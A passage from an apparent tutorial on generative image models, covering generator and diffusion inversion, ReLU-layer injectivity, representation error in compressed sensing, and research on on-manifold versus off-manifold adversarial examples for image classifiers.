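An encoder returns one code even if the image has several, and which one depends on how it was trained. Suppose the codes of the circle generator are spread evenly between 0 and 4π, so each point has two codes, θ and θ + 2π. If we train an encoder to minimise the squared error between its output and the true code, it learns to output the average of the two, θ + π, which produces the point on the opposite side of the circle. An autoencoder avoids this by comparing images instead of codes, so θ and θ + 2π are equally good answers.

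### Running a sampler backwards

As described earlier, a deterministic diffusion sampler repeats the step

x_new = x + h × v(x, t)

so one can try to undo the steps one by one. Barancikova, Shmelev and Salvi (2026), in *Stable and Near-Reversible Diffusion ODE Solvers for Image Editing*, show that the widely used sampler DDIM has this form after a change of variables. Rearranging gives

x = x_new − h × v(x, t)

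but the unknown x is now on both sides. The usual shortcut is to evaluate v at x_new, which is known, in place of x.

Suppose a step computes x + 0.5 sin x, which turns x = 1 into 1.421. To recover x, the shortcut evaluates the sine at 1.421 and returns 1.421 − 0.5 sin(1.421) = 0.926 instead of 1. Evaluating the sine at 0.926 gives 1.421 − 0.5 sin(0.926) = 1.021, the next round gives 0.994, and the values converge to 1. This repetition requires extra runs of the network, which *An Iteration-Free Fixed-Point Estimator for Diffusion Inversion* (2025) tries to avoid. *Timestep Rescheduling in Diffusion Inversion* (2026) notes that without a correction, the errors accumulate from step to step.

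The repetition is sure to converge if h × v always changes by less than a fixed fraction of the change in x. The step is then also injective. A larger step may not be injective, as the earlier example x + 2 sin x showed, so an image may have more than one starting noise. Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem guarantees at least one.

Some samplers are exactly reversible by design. One type computes each state from the previous two:

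x_next = a × x_previous + b × x_current + c × v(x_current, t)

Going backwards, we know x_next and x_current, so we can compute v and solve for x_previous. Coupling layers in normalizing flows use the same trick. However, these exactly reversible samplers are less stable. Barancikova and colleagues report that image quality often drops sharply during large edits, and recommend a method that is only nearly reversible.

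In *There and Back Again*, Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja (2024) compared the noise recovered by the standard shortcut with the noise that had produced the image. The recovered noise contained patterns that true starting noise lacks. For the image model SDXL, the strongest correlations within small patches averaged 0.155, compared with 0.036 for true noise. The errors were largest in plain areas such as sky and arose mainly in the first tenth of the inversion steps. Replacing those first steps with ordinary random noising removed most of the correlation but made the result partly random.

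### Three ways in which several codes can fit

Two different codes may produce exactly the same image, as 0 and 2π do on the circle. Symmetry is a common cause. If a code lists the positions of two identical balls, swapping the positions leaves the image unchanged. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) discusses such symmetries and also a different case, in which a small ball is hidden behind a larger one. The small ball can move around while hidden without changing the image, so a whole region of codes gives one image.

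The hidden ball is an example of a flat direction, a direction in code space along which the image doesn't change. The Jacobian J of a generator is the matrix of rates at which each pixel value changes with each number in the code, so a small change v to the code changes the image by about Jv. If Jv = 0 for some nonzero v, the Jacobian has deficient rank, meaning that its rank is lower than the dimension of the code. When this happens throughout a region, different codes in that region give the same image. Deficient rank at a single point doesn't imply this, since z³ has slope zero at z = 0 and is still injective. Different codes can also give the same image when the Jacobian has full rank everywhere. In the circle example, the image moves at speed 1 at every code, but every point has infinitely many codes.

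Finally, distant codes may give images that are nearly but not exactly identical. Replace the circle by a slowly widening spiral,

G(z) = (1 + 0.01z) × (cos z, sin z), for z ≥ 0

This generator is injective because the image's distance from the origin grows with z. But the codes 0 and 2π give nearby images, (1, 0) and about (1.063, 0), so a little noise in the image is enough to make an inversion return the wrong code.

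It is unclear how often this happens in trained generators. In *Precise Recovery of Latent Vectors from Generative Adversarial Networks*, Lipton and Tripathi (2017) inverted 1,000 images made by a GAN with 100-number codes. Plain gradient descent recovered the original code 98% of the time. Each number in a code had to lie between −1 and 1, and in some failed searches, numbers got stuck at those limits. Resetting such numbers at random raised success to 100%. They also ran the search 1,000 times on an image that the GAN had not produced, and the recovered codes were over a thousand times closer together than random codes. This suggests that the image had one best code, although they knew of no theoretical reason why it should.

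*Gradient-based deterministic inversion of geophysical data with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) reports less consistent results for a GAN whose code has only 15 numbers. For one of two test images, every search that recovered the image also recovered the code, but for the other, searches often recovered the image without the code. These searches ran for a tenth as many steps as Lipton and Tripathi's, so some may not have finished.

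### When is a ReLU layer injective?

ReLU turns both (3, −2) and (3, −7) into (3, 0). The pair ReLU(z), ReLU(−z) keeps everything. For z = (3, −2) the pair is (3, 0) and (0, 2), and subtracting the second from the first gives back (3, −2). In general,

z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z)

The pair needs twice as many outputs as inputs, and no ReLU layer can be injective with fewer. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues, 2020) proves this for layers of the form ReLU(Wx), where x has n entries and W has m rows w₁, …, wₘ. A positive output wᵢ · x gives an equation for x, and recovering x takes n independent equations. The paper proves that the layer is injective exactly when, for every x, the rows with wᵢ · x ≥ 0 include n independent ones.

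The minimum of 2n follows from comparing x with −x. We can choose x so that no nonzero row gives exactly zero. Any row that gives a positive value for x gives a negative value for −x, so the two inputs rely on entirely different rows. Each input needs n rows, so together they need at least 2n.

A layer with random weights needs more rows to be injective. For any one input, about half the units are active, and Lei and colleagues show that 2.1n rows usually suffice to recover that input. But injectivity has to hold for all inputs, and some activate unusually few units. For independent, normally distributed weights and large n, Puthawala and colleagues proved that a layer is almost never injective with up to 3.3n rows and almost always injective with at least 10.5n. Others later predicted a sharp threshold at about 8.34n. *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues, 2023)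 refuted that figure and used methods from statistical physics to predict about 6.7n. *The injectivity threshold of a Gaussian ReLU layer* (Xie, 2026) proved that a sharp threshold exists between 4n and 7n and that the formula behind the 2023 prediction is correct. Evaluating the formula numerically gives about 6.698n.

These numbers do not show whether a trained generator is injective, because training changes the weights. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that checking whether a given layer is injective is coNP-complete, so no efficient general test exists unless P = NP. A network can also be injective even if one of its layers is not, because that layer may never receive two different inputs that it maps to the same output.

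Many generators use leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant α instead of setting them to zero. A leaky layer is injective whenever the matrix W is. But if α = 0.001, the inputs −5 and −10 give −0.005 and −0.01, which are nearly the same. Puthawala and colleagues therefore also study stability, asking for a constant C > 0 such that

‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≥ C × ‖z − z′‖

for all codes z and z′. If this holds, codes whose images differ by at most d are at most d/C apart. For the pair ReLU(z), ReLU(−z) we can take C = 1/√2, so images that differ by 0.01 have codes at most 0.015 apart.

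Exact duplicates are easy to avoid if the images have enough dimensions. Two curves that cross in a plane can be nudged apart in three-dimensional space. Similarly, Puthawala and colleagues prove that an injective network can approximate any network with n inputs and at least 2n + 1 outputs as closely as desired. In their early experiments, injective GANs also improved inference without losing expressive power. But nudging a generator until it is injective may only turn exact duplicates into near-duplicates, as when the circle becomes a spiral.

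A generator may also become injective without special design. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) gives conditions under which a learned generator matches codes and images one to one. An important one is that the code has exactly as many dimensions as the data manifold. Large GANs seem unlikely to meet this condition. If the estimate of 44 local dimensions for StyleGAN2 is right, moving the code in most of its 512 directions would barely change the image.

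### The density of an image with several codes

If G is injective, we can compute the density of an image from its one code. For a normalizing flow,

p(x) = p(z) / |det J(z)|, where G(z) = x

The denominator is the factor by which G stretches volume near z. Jang and colleagues point out that this formula is available because the map is one to one. If several codes produce x, each contributes, and the density is a sum:

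p(x) = Σ p(z) / |det J(z)|, over all z with G(z) = x

For a generator with a short code, one measures density along the range and replaces |det J| by √det(JᵀJ). On the circle this factor is 1 everywhere. Suppose the codes are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation π. The point at angle θ has the codes θ, θ ± 2π, θ ± 4π and so on, so its density per unit of length is

p(θ) = p(z = θ) + p(z = θ + 2π) + p(z = θ − 2π) + …

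| Point | From one nearest code | From all codes |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.127 | 0.161 |
| (−1, 0) | 0.077 | 0.157 |

The one-code formula makes (1, 0) look 65% more likely than (−1, 0), but the true difference is 3%. The result also depends on which code the inversion finds. If it returns 2π for (1, 0), the formula gives 0.017, about a tenth of the true density. Running the inversion many times and summing the contributions of the distinct codes helps, but the total remains too low until the search has found every code that contributes substantially.

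Even the sum can fail if G has flat directions, in which changing the code doesn't change the image. If z has a standard normal distribution and G(z) = max(0, z), half of all codes produce the image 0. That image has probability one half, so it has no finite density, and the formula would divide by zero.

The formula is exact but less useful when different codes produce nearly identical images. On the spiral, neighbouring turns are only about 0.06 apart, so if the image contains noise of that size, its density depends on codes from several turns.

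### Tests that inspect codes

Some tests classify an image by its code, such as the small-norm test that Asim and colleagues used for their flow. On the circle, where each image has many codes, such a test is not well defined. With a norm cut-off of 4, the image (1, 0) passes if the search finds the code 0 and fails if it finds 2π. Always using the code with the smallest norm would make the test well defined, but the search would have to find that code.

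Errors in the inversion can matter just as much. In Staniszewski and colleagues' data for the pixel-based model DeepFloyd IF, the recovered noise had a standard deviation of 0.72 in detailed areas and 0.46 in plain ones, compared with 1 for true noise. Each image has 64 × 64 pixels with three values per pixel, so true noise has a length close to √12,288, or about 111. If the recovered values average about zero, their typical length is below 80. A strict test for normal noise would therefore reject images that the model had just produced from normal noise.

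Inversion errors matter less when a test only looks for a known signal in the code, because the test can still work if inversion recovers enough of that signal. For example, inversion-based watermarking, which *FARI* (2026) studies, hides a pattern in the starting noise of a diffusion model and later looks for it in the recovered noise.

### Distance from the range

The distance of an image x from the range is unaffected by all this. It is

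min ‖G(z) − x‖ over all codes z = min ‖y − x‖ over all images y in the range

The right-hand side does not contain codes, so it makes no difference whether one code or many produce the nearest image. Having several codes that produce exactly the same image can even make the search easier, since finding any one of them is enough.

The computed distance, however, may depend on how the codes are arranged. With G(z) = max(0, z) and the target 1, a search that starts at z = −1 never moves, because the loss is flat there. The computed distance is then 1, although the code z = 1 produces the target exactly. Apart from rounding, the computed distance can be too large but never too small, as with an autoencoder's reconstruction error. A small distance therefore shows that an image is close to the range, but a large one may only mean that the search failed.

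## What goes wrong when producible images and real images differ?

Trained generators have no code for some real images, and they also produce some images outside the set of real images. The usual ways of fixing the first fault tend to make the second worse.

### Real images without a preimage

If a real image x has no preimage under the generator, even a perfect search returns a different image. The distance r from x to the generator's range is called the representation error because it counts as a fault in the generator.

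Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017), in *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, worked out what this error costs in compressed sensing, where one recovers an image from fewer measurements than it has pixel values, as in a fast medical scan. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so the list of m measurements is

y = Ax + η

where the matrix A holds the weights and η is noise. Many images fit the same measurements, so one has to assume something about x. Bora and colleagues assume that it lies near the range of a generator. They search for a code ẑ that makes ‖AG(z) − y‖ small, and return the image G(ẑ).

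Suppose the generator is a ReLU network with d layers and codes of k numbers, and the weights in A are random and normally distributed. If m is at least some constant times k × d × log n, then with high probability

‖G(ẑ) − x‖ ≤ 6r + 3‖η‖ + 2ε

where ε is the amount by which the search fell short of the best possible fit. The proof needs two facts about A, both of which hold with high probability. A at most doubles the length of any one fixed vector, and it shrinks the distance between any two images in the range to no less than, say, 0.8 of what it was.

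1. Let p be the projection of x onto the range, so p is at distance r from x. The measurements of p differ from those of x by at most 2r, and therefore from y by at most 2r + ‖η‖.
2. The search fits y at least as well as p does, apart from ε. So AG(ẑ) differs from y by at most 2r + ‖η‖ + ε.
3. Adding the two, AG(ẑ) and Ap differ by at most 4r + 2‖η‖ + ε.
4. Both images are in the range, so G(ẑ) and p are at most 1/0.8 times as far apart as their measurements, or 5r + 2.5‖η‖ + 1.25ε. Going from p to x adds another r, which gives 6r + 2.5‖η‖ + 1.25ε.

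The output is in the range, so its error is at least r. With no noise and a perfect search, the error is therefore between r and 6r, and extra measurements cannot reduce it below r.

Using a VAE with 20-number codes trained on handwritten digits, Bora and colleagues matched the accuracy of Lasso at 400 measurements with only 25. Lasso is a standard method that assumes most values in the image are zero. But the VAE stopped improving beyond about 100 measurements, and Lasso overtook it somewhere above 500 measurements, out of a possible 784. The search worked well, since it recovered the VAE's own images almost perfectly from very few measurements. To estimate the representation error directly, Bora and colleagues gave the search the complete image. The average squared error was still 0.005 per pixel, compared with 0.009 for 100 measurements.

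A squared error of 0.005 corresponds to a root mean square of about 0.07 per pixel. The adversarial changes that Szegedy and colleagues used to reduce accuracy on digits to zero had a root mean square of about 0.06. So an untouched digit was at least as far from this VAE's range as those adversarial digits were from their originals. (The comparison is rough, because the networks differ and a search can overestimate the distance.)

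The error grows when the images differ from the training data. In *Modeling Sparse Deviations for Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, Dhar, Grover and Ermon (2018) trained a VAE on digits and used it to recover characters from 50 alphabets. With 100 measurements, it still returned shapes that looked like digits, and more measurements hardly helped.

### What trained GANs leave out

A generator's range covers some kinds of image worse than others. Asim and colleagues trained a GAN on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with relatively few people who are older, have darker skin, or wear beards or glasses. When they used it to recover faces with these features, it failed completely on darker skin tones and accessories. A smaller GAN removed one man's glasses and beard. A normalizing flow trained on the same photographs kept them, so a model with a wide enough range could still recover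 the missing features. Anyone who treats distance from the range as a warning sign would find such faces more suspicious than others.

Rarity only partly explains why GANs leave objects out. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) compared the objects in 10,000 generated images with those in 10,000 real ones, using a network that assigns each pixel to one of 336 kinds of object. A GAN trained on photographs of churches produced too few people, cars and fences. People were more frequent than fountains in the real photographs, but the GAN underproduced people more. An older GAN trained on bedrooms even produced too few beds. Bau and colleagues suggest that GANs omit things that are hard to generate, but they leave open why some frequent objects are omitted when rarer ones are not.

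Better GANs had smaller gaps. Bau and colleagues summarised the mismatch in object statistics between generated and real images as a single distance. For bedrooms, this distance was 428 for WGAN-GP, 85 for Progressive GAN and 23 for StyleGAN, compared with about 6 between two samples of real photographs. All three GANs date from 2017 or 2018, so these figures are weak evidence of the size of the gaps in current models.

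These counts describe what a GAN usually produces. An object that is missing from 10,000 samples could still be in the range, so Bau and colleagues also tried to reconstruct individual photographs. Searching over codes didn't work for their 15-layer GAN, even when the target was one of its own images. They therefore split the generator into early layers g₀ and late layers g₁,

G(z) = g₁(g₀(z))

and searched over the inputs of g₁ instead. Every image that G produces is also an output of g₁, so the range of g₁ contains the range of G. If g₁ cannot produce a photograph, neither can G.

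For example, in the small ReLU generator from earlier, g₀(z) = (z, −z) and g₁ replaces negative values with zero. G then produces only two half-lines, while g₁ with free inputs produces every point that has no negative coordinate, including (0.5, 0.5), which G misses. Since g₁ cannot produce (−1, 0), G can't either.

The search over inputs of g₁ recovered the GAN's own images almost perfectly. With real photographs, the GAN left out large human figures and the parallel bars of a fence, drawing the scene as if they had never been there rather than drawing them badly. In one reconstruction, a dining table with a white cloth looked like a bed with a white sheet.

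This is good evidence, but not proof, that the objects are outside the range. The search penalised inputs that differed much from what g₀ would supply, so it might have missed an unusual input that would have worked. Also, although the search recovers the GAN's own images well, it may not find the closest match to a photograph.

### Producible images that are not real

Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi (2019), in *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models*, found that GANs can produce images quite unlike their training data. They mainly used DCGANs, an early type of GAN, to generate 32 × 32 colour images. They picked 128 target images from four other collections of faces, shoes, handwritten characters and assorted objects, then searched for codes that made the generators produce images close to these targets.

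The table gives the root mean square error per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, for generators with normally distributed codes.

| Generator trained on | 100 numbers in the code | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

The generators trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN produced recognisable versions of all the targets shown, but the generator trained on coloured digits failed. Pasquini and colleagues relate the difference to variety in the training data. A generator trained on varied images has many parts to combine, and some combinations are images it was not trained to make. Longer codes also brought the images closer to their targets.

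With 512-number codes, the GAN trained on CIFAR-10 came within 0.06 of pictures of shoes and faces, while the VAE of Bora and colleagues typically came within only 0.07 of real digits, the kind of image it was trained on. The models and images are too different for an exact comparison, but the results show that we can learn little from a single distance without knowing which generator it refers to.

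Between 99% and 100% of the codes also passed a statistical test of whether their numbers came from the distribution that the generator normally uses, so a check of the code alone would have let these images through. When Pasquini and colleagues fixed the class that the generator had to draw, the errors rose, but the GANs still produced the foreign images, whichever class it was. One family of GANs, built from residual networks, resisted even after training on varied images. Pasquini and colleagues suspect that its architecture is the reason, but did not establish this.

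### Bridges between separate classes

Unreal images also turn up without anyone looking for them. Suppose the real data are "images" of a single pixel, half of them near −1 and half near 1, each with noise of standard deviation 0.05. The codes have a standard normal distribution and the generator is

G(z) = tanh(10z)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. As z goes from negative to positive, the output passes through every value in between. About 8.7% of outputs fall between −0.8 and 0.8, where real data almost never occur. Making the function ten times steeper reduces this to 0.9%. It cannot reach zero, because a continuous function cannot jump over the gap.

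If the codes are instead drawn from two normal distributions, centred on −2.5 and 2.5 with standard deviation 0.5, the codes that lead into the gap lie in the rarely used region between the two centres. The bridge is still in the generator's range, but fewer than one output in a million falls in the gap, even with the original tanh(10z).

The theorem of Jang and colleagues mentioned earlier covers this kind of mismatch. In their model of the data, each class lies on its own manifold, and noise spreads the images around it. They prove that if the classes are far enough apart relative to the noise, there is a density threshold above which the images form separate pieces, each containing at most one class. If the codes come from too few normal distributions, the generator's images above the threshold form a different number of pieces, and some of those images lie outside every piece of the data.

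The version with a fixed threshold seems to hold only if there is some limit on how steep the generator is. In the example, the density of tanh(10z) at the midpoint of the gap is only 0.04. With a threshold of 0.5, the region where the generator's density exceeds the threshold therefore has two pieces, as it does for the data, even though the generator's codes come from a single normal distribution. Without a limit on steepness, we can only make the weaker statement that some probability must fall in the gap.

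Jang and colleagues trained normalizing flows on three sets of points in the plane: two half-moons, three spiral arms, and two concentric circles. One type of model drew its codes from one fewer normal distribution than there were classes, while the other had one normal distribution per class and used the class labels to match each class to its distribution. Density plots showed clear bridges between the classes for the first type and mostly separate pieces for the second.

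They then tested how well each model could undo an off-manifold change. They moved points by 0.2 at right angles to the true curve, used each model to project them back, and measured how far each point landed from where it started.

| Data | Mean error, too few parts | Mean error, one part per class |
|---|---|---|
| Two moons | 0.647 | 0.148 |
| Spirals | 1.523 | 0.443 |
| Circles | 0.699 | 0.180 |

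Leaving the points alone would have given an error of 0.2, so the models with too few parts did three to eight times worse than doing nothing. Models with one part per class did slightly better than doing nothing on the moons and circles, but on the spirals their error was still more than twice as large.

Jang and colleagues found two causes. Some searches started on the wrong class and got stuck there, and others moved along a bridge and stopped at a point off the manifold. The class-aware method also started a search on each class, which helps with the first problem whatever the shape of the model. The improvement in the table therefore combines the effects of matching the number of parts, using labels and choosing better starts. In a further test with the same number of starts for both methods, the class-aware one still gave classification boundaries closer to the ideal, but Jang and colleagues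 judged this only by eye.

These are toy data, with two dimensions and a known number of classes. Real images have thousands of dimensions, and a single class may consist of several pieces, so nobody knows how many parts the codes should have. The models are also flows, whose range is the whole plane. The bridges are regions where the models assign too much probability, and a test that only checks whether a point is in the range would not detect them.

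### Ways to widen the range

One way to reach more real images is to add a correction to the generator's output. Dhar and colleagues allow any image of the form

G(z) + v

where v is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero. They search for z and v together by minimising

‖v‖₁ + λ‖A(G(z) + v) − y‖²

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of v, and penalizing it keeps the correction sparse. λ sets how closely the result must fit the measurements. The error kept falling with extra measurements after the plain VAE's error had levelled off, and the model trained on digits began to adapt to other alphabets at about 200 measurements. But allowing a wider set of images also requires more measurements. If v has at most l nonzero entries, the number needed for the guarantee is roughly proportional to k + l rather than k.

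The effect of such a correction on an adversarial example depends on how many pixels the attack changes. Of the two changes with equal ℓ2 norm compared earlier, the single-pixel change needs one nonzero entry in v (‖v‖₁ = 0.84), while the faint change to all 784 pixels needs 784 (‖v‖₁ = 23.5). A sparse correction would therefore reproduce the single-pixel change easily and mostly leave out the faint one.

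A second method is to search over the inputs of a later layer, as Bau and colleagues did. *Exploiting GAN Internal Capacity for High-Quality Reconstruction of Natural Images* (2019) points out that the first layer of a GAN usually has ten to a hundred times as many values as the code. Intermediate layer optimisation first finds the best code ẑ and then looks for a correction c to the values inside the network, so that the output is

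g₁(g₀(ẑ) + c)

Another variant blends the inner values from several codes using adjustable weights. In the small ReLU example, letting the inner values vary freely expanded two half-lines into a quarter of the plane.

g₁ was trained only on inputs from g₀, so it may not produce sensible images from other inputs. Users therefore limit c, for example by stopping the search early or requiring c to be sparse. *Score-Guided Intermediate Layer Optimization* (Daras, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) replaced the sparsity limit with a second generative model that had learned which inner values are plausible, and obtained better reconstructions, especially from few measurements.

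One can also train g₁ to produce realistic images from altered inner values. *Regularized Training of Intermediate Layers for Generative Models for Inverse Problems* does this by adding random changes to those values while the GAN is training. When the number of measurements was 10% to 25% of the number of pixel values, the gain in image quality corresponded to a 25% to 31% lower squared error. Training and inversion took about as much computation as before, but one has to retrain the GAN, and the tests used only three sets of 12 faces.

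Invertible models have no representation error because their range includes every image, but that means it includes every unwanted image too. Asim and colleagues analysed a simplified version in which G is linear, and found that each extra measurement in effect lets the method use one more dimension of the model. The recovery error can therefore keep shrinking as measurements are added, while a GAN's error levels off at its representation error. The method was slow in 2019, taking around 11 minutes on a graphics card to recover images of 128 × 128 pixels.

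Widening the range has this side effect in general. If a new range contains the old one, every image, including an adversarial example, is at least as close to the new range as to the old. Longer codes have a similar effect in practice. Bora and colleagues expected them to reduce the error on real images, and Pasquini and colleagues found in their experiments that they also brought the generator closer to images unrelated to its training data.

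Whether widening the range helps depends on where it widens. In the circle example, the natural image (3, 0) was 2 away from the range, and the altered image (1.2, 0) was only 0.2 away. If we thicken the circle evenly, 0.2 is enough to include the altered image. Including the natural image requires thickening it by 2, which also includes everything in between. Training the generator on the missing kind of picture could extend the range towards (3, 0) without thickening it everywhere else, but we would need to know which pictures are missing and have examples of them.

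## Do adversarial examples lie off the manifold?

In the circle example, we chose the altered image (1.2, 0) to lie off the manifold. Measurements suggest that ordinary attacks on trained classifiers also almost always produce images off the manifold. But adversarial examples don't have to lie off the manifold, since attackers who search only on it can find them there too.

### Measuring the distance

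Measuring how far an image is from the data manifold requires knowing the manifold. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) therefore made a dataset, FONTS, whose manifold is known. It contains the letters A to J from 1,000 typefaces, each randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated, then drawn at 28 × 28 pixels. Six numbers describe the transformation, so the images of one letter in one typeface form a manifold of at most six dimensions, and the drawing program is an exact generator for it.

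They attacked classifiers trained on FONTS with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and stopped each attack as soon as the label changed. For each of 4,377 adversarial examples, they then searched for the transformation that gave the closest image, keeping the letter and typeface fixed. The closest image was almost always the original test image. The distance to the manifold was therefore about equal to the length of the change, ‖δ‖₂, so the attacks left the manifold almost at a right angle.

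No exact generator exists for the handwritten digits of EMNIST or the pictures of clothing in Fashion-MNIST, so Stutz and colleagues measured the distance of each adversarial example from the flat subspace spanned by its 50 nearest neighbours. The adversarial examples again lay clearly off this subspace, and on EMNIST the distance again matched the length of the change. For digits this is partly obvious, since the corners of the image are always black and any attack that brightens them produces an image unlike any in the data.

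A random change would also be almost perpendicular to the manifold, so the right angle is less informative than it seems. On average, a random direction in 784 dimensions has only 6/784 of its squared length in any given six-dimensional subspace. A small random change to a FONTS image would therefore move it away from the manifold by about √(1 − 6/784), or 99.6%, of the change's length. With the 50-dimensional subspaces, the figure is about 97%. But random changes rarely fool a classifier, so leaving the manifold cannot be enough to make an image adversarial. The measurements do show that ordinary attacks don't move images far along the manifold.

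Stutz and colleagues also argue that we should expect attacks to leave the manifold. Suppose training has made the classifier's loss constant on the manifold near an image x.

1. Moving from x to a nearby point x′ on the manifold does not change the loss. By the mean value theorem, the gradient somewhere between the two points is at a right angle to x′ − x.
2. As x′ approaches x, the direction of x′ − x approaches a direction along the manifold, and the gradient approaches the gradient at x.
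3. The gradient at x is therefore at a right angle to every direction along the manifold, and an attack that follows it starts by leaving.

On the circle, for example, if the loss depends only on the distance from the origin, its gradient points straight outwards or straight inwards.

The argument holds only if the loss on the manifold is small but positive. If the loss were exactly zero there, the gradient would also be zero, because the loss cannot be negative. The argument also applies only where the loss is constant, so it does not cover an image with an on-manifold adversarial example nearby.

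### Adversarial examples on the manifold

An attacker can stay on the manifold by changing the code instead of the pixels. Starting from an image with code z, Stutz and colleagues look for a small change ζ that solves

maximise loss(G(z + ζ)), with no entry of ζ larger than 0.3 in size

Changing the latent code might turn an image of a 5 into a 6, and a classifier that answers "6" would then be right. The changed image therefore counts as an adversarial example only if the original label is still the most probable one under the true data distribution. In practice, a separate generator is used for each class.

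The exact generator was available for FONTS, so the adversarial examples found with it are on the manifold by construction. On-manifold adversarial examples therefore exist for at least one dataset. The generators for the other datasets were learned using VAE-GANs, which are autoencoders whose decoder is also trained against a discriminator, as in a GAN. Many of the changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. On CelebA, most of the results were unrealistic because the generators were not good enough. On every dataset, on-manifold examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones.

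Stutz and colleagues claim that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, meaning mistakes on new images from the same distribution as the training data. To test this, they trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. As more data reduced the test error, on-manifold attacks also succeeded less often. The relationship was clear on FONTS and EMNIST and weaker on Fashion-MNIST. The success rate of ordinary attacks, however, hardly depended on the test error. If ordinary adversarial examples were also generalisation errors, extra data should have made those attacks less successful too.

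Training on on-manifold adversarial examples should therefore improve accuracy on clean images. It improved accuracy substantially on FONTS, especially when there were few training images. The benefit was smaller on EMNIST and mostly disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, where the generators were less accurate. It returned when Stutz and colleagues replaced the generator with adversarially chosen shifts, rotations and similar transformations. When they used one generator for all classes, changing the code often changed the image's class, and accuracy fell slightly.

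Xiao and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack on larger datasets. Their pixel attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step that increases the loss and then moves the image back within the budget if necessary. Their code attack did the same to the code of a generator. They also tried adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from adversarial examples made during training. Each table cell gives accuracy under the pixel attack, then under the code attack.

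| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4% / 11% | 5% / 3% | 0% / 0.3% |
| On pixel attacks | 96% / 16% | 50% / 9% | 39% / 7% |
| On code attacks | 2% / 97% | 3% / 27% | 0% / 28% |
| On both | 96% / 96% | 50% / 29% | 38% / 21% |

Training against either attack gave little protection against the other. Xiao and colleagues also conclude that on-manifold attacks are stronger in general, but for ordinarily trained classifiers the table supports this only on CIFAR-10. The two attacks' budgets also aren't comparable, because a small change to a latent code can change the image a lot.

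Using the same ℓ2 budget for each attack, Xiao and colleagues changed CIFAR-10 images only along the 500 directions in which images of the class vary most, or only along the 500 in which they vary least. Accuracy fell to 12% with the first restriction, 22% with the second and 5% with neither. They call the first kind of attack on-manifold, but this treats the manifold as flat. On a full circle, the data vary equally in both directions of the plane, so a step straight outwards would count as on-manifold even though it leaves the circle.

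### Images made from scratch

In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) generated adversarial images from scratch instead of altering existing ones. They trained a GAN to generate images of a requested class, then searched its latent codes for images that a target classifier would get wrong. The search minimised a sum of three terms. The first favoured images that the target classifier misclassified, the second kept the code near a random starting point so that the results would vary, and the third favoured images that a second classifier, trained with the GAN, still assigned to the requested class.

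Without an original image to supply the true label, a generated image may not belong to the requested class. The search selects images that the classifier assigns to a different class, and these can include images that the GAN drew badly. Song and colleagues therefore showed each image to five people, who could also answer that it belonged to no class, and counted an attack as successful only if the majority chose the requested class. On real handwritten digits, such majority votes were right 99.6% of the time.

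Of the generated digits, 87% fooled one classifier with a certified defence and 89% fooled another. For the digit 1, the rates were only 48% and 57%. The certificates guarantee that ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1 can fool the first classifier on at most 35% of images and the second on at most 6%. These guarantees still hold because the generated images are not small changes to existing ones. Between 84% and 91% of generated images fooled adversarially trained classifiers for digits, house numbers and faces.

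The people in this study recognised the digits, but when shown a generated digit next to a real one, they picked out the generated one 77% to 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. So these images are in the GAN's range and have the right label, but they are not quite like the data. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) repeated the label check with StyleGAN on 4,800 adversarial images, mostly of scenes such as rooms and buildings, and the majority vote matched the intended label for 99.2% of them. Attackers have also broken Defense-GAN by searching within a generator's range, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes.

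### A limit on every classifier

These attacks worked on particular classifiers. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, prove a result about all classifiers, under two assumptions. Images are G(z) for codes z of d numbers with a standard normal distribution, and G is smooth. The simplest version of smoothness is

‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ L × ‖z − z′‖

for some constant L. The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Let Φ(a) be the probability that a standard normal number is below a. If a set of codes has probability Φ(a), then the codes within distance t of the set have probability at least Φ(a + t), however many dimensions there are.

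Suppose a classifier divides the images into two equally probable classes. The codes of the second class have probability 1/2 = Φ(0), so the codes within t of them have probability at least Φ(t). Therefore at least Φ(t) − 1/2 of all codes belong to the first class and lie within t of the second. The same holds with the classes exchanged, and smoothness turns a distance of t between codes into a distance of at most L × t between images. The share of images that have a differently labelled image within L × t is therefore at least

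2Φ(t) − 1

which is 68% for t = 1 and 95% for t = 2. With ten equally probable classes it is already about 89% for t = 1.

Whether L × t is small compared with the length of an image depends on d, the number of dimensions in the code. If we scale the images to have the same average length as their codes, their typical length is about √d. With L = 1, a change of length 2 is then 20% of an image's length when d = 100 and 2% when d = 10,000. So if a generator is smooth and its codes have many dimensions, there are small changes to its images that alter the label.

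The theorem does not by itself show that on-manifold adversarial examples exist. It concerns changes in the classifier's answer, which need not be mistakes. It would apply even to a classifier that agreed with people on every image in the range and so had no adversarial examples there. That classifier's label would change because the image had become something else.

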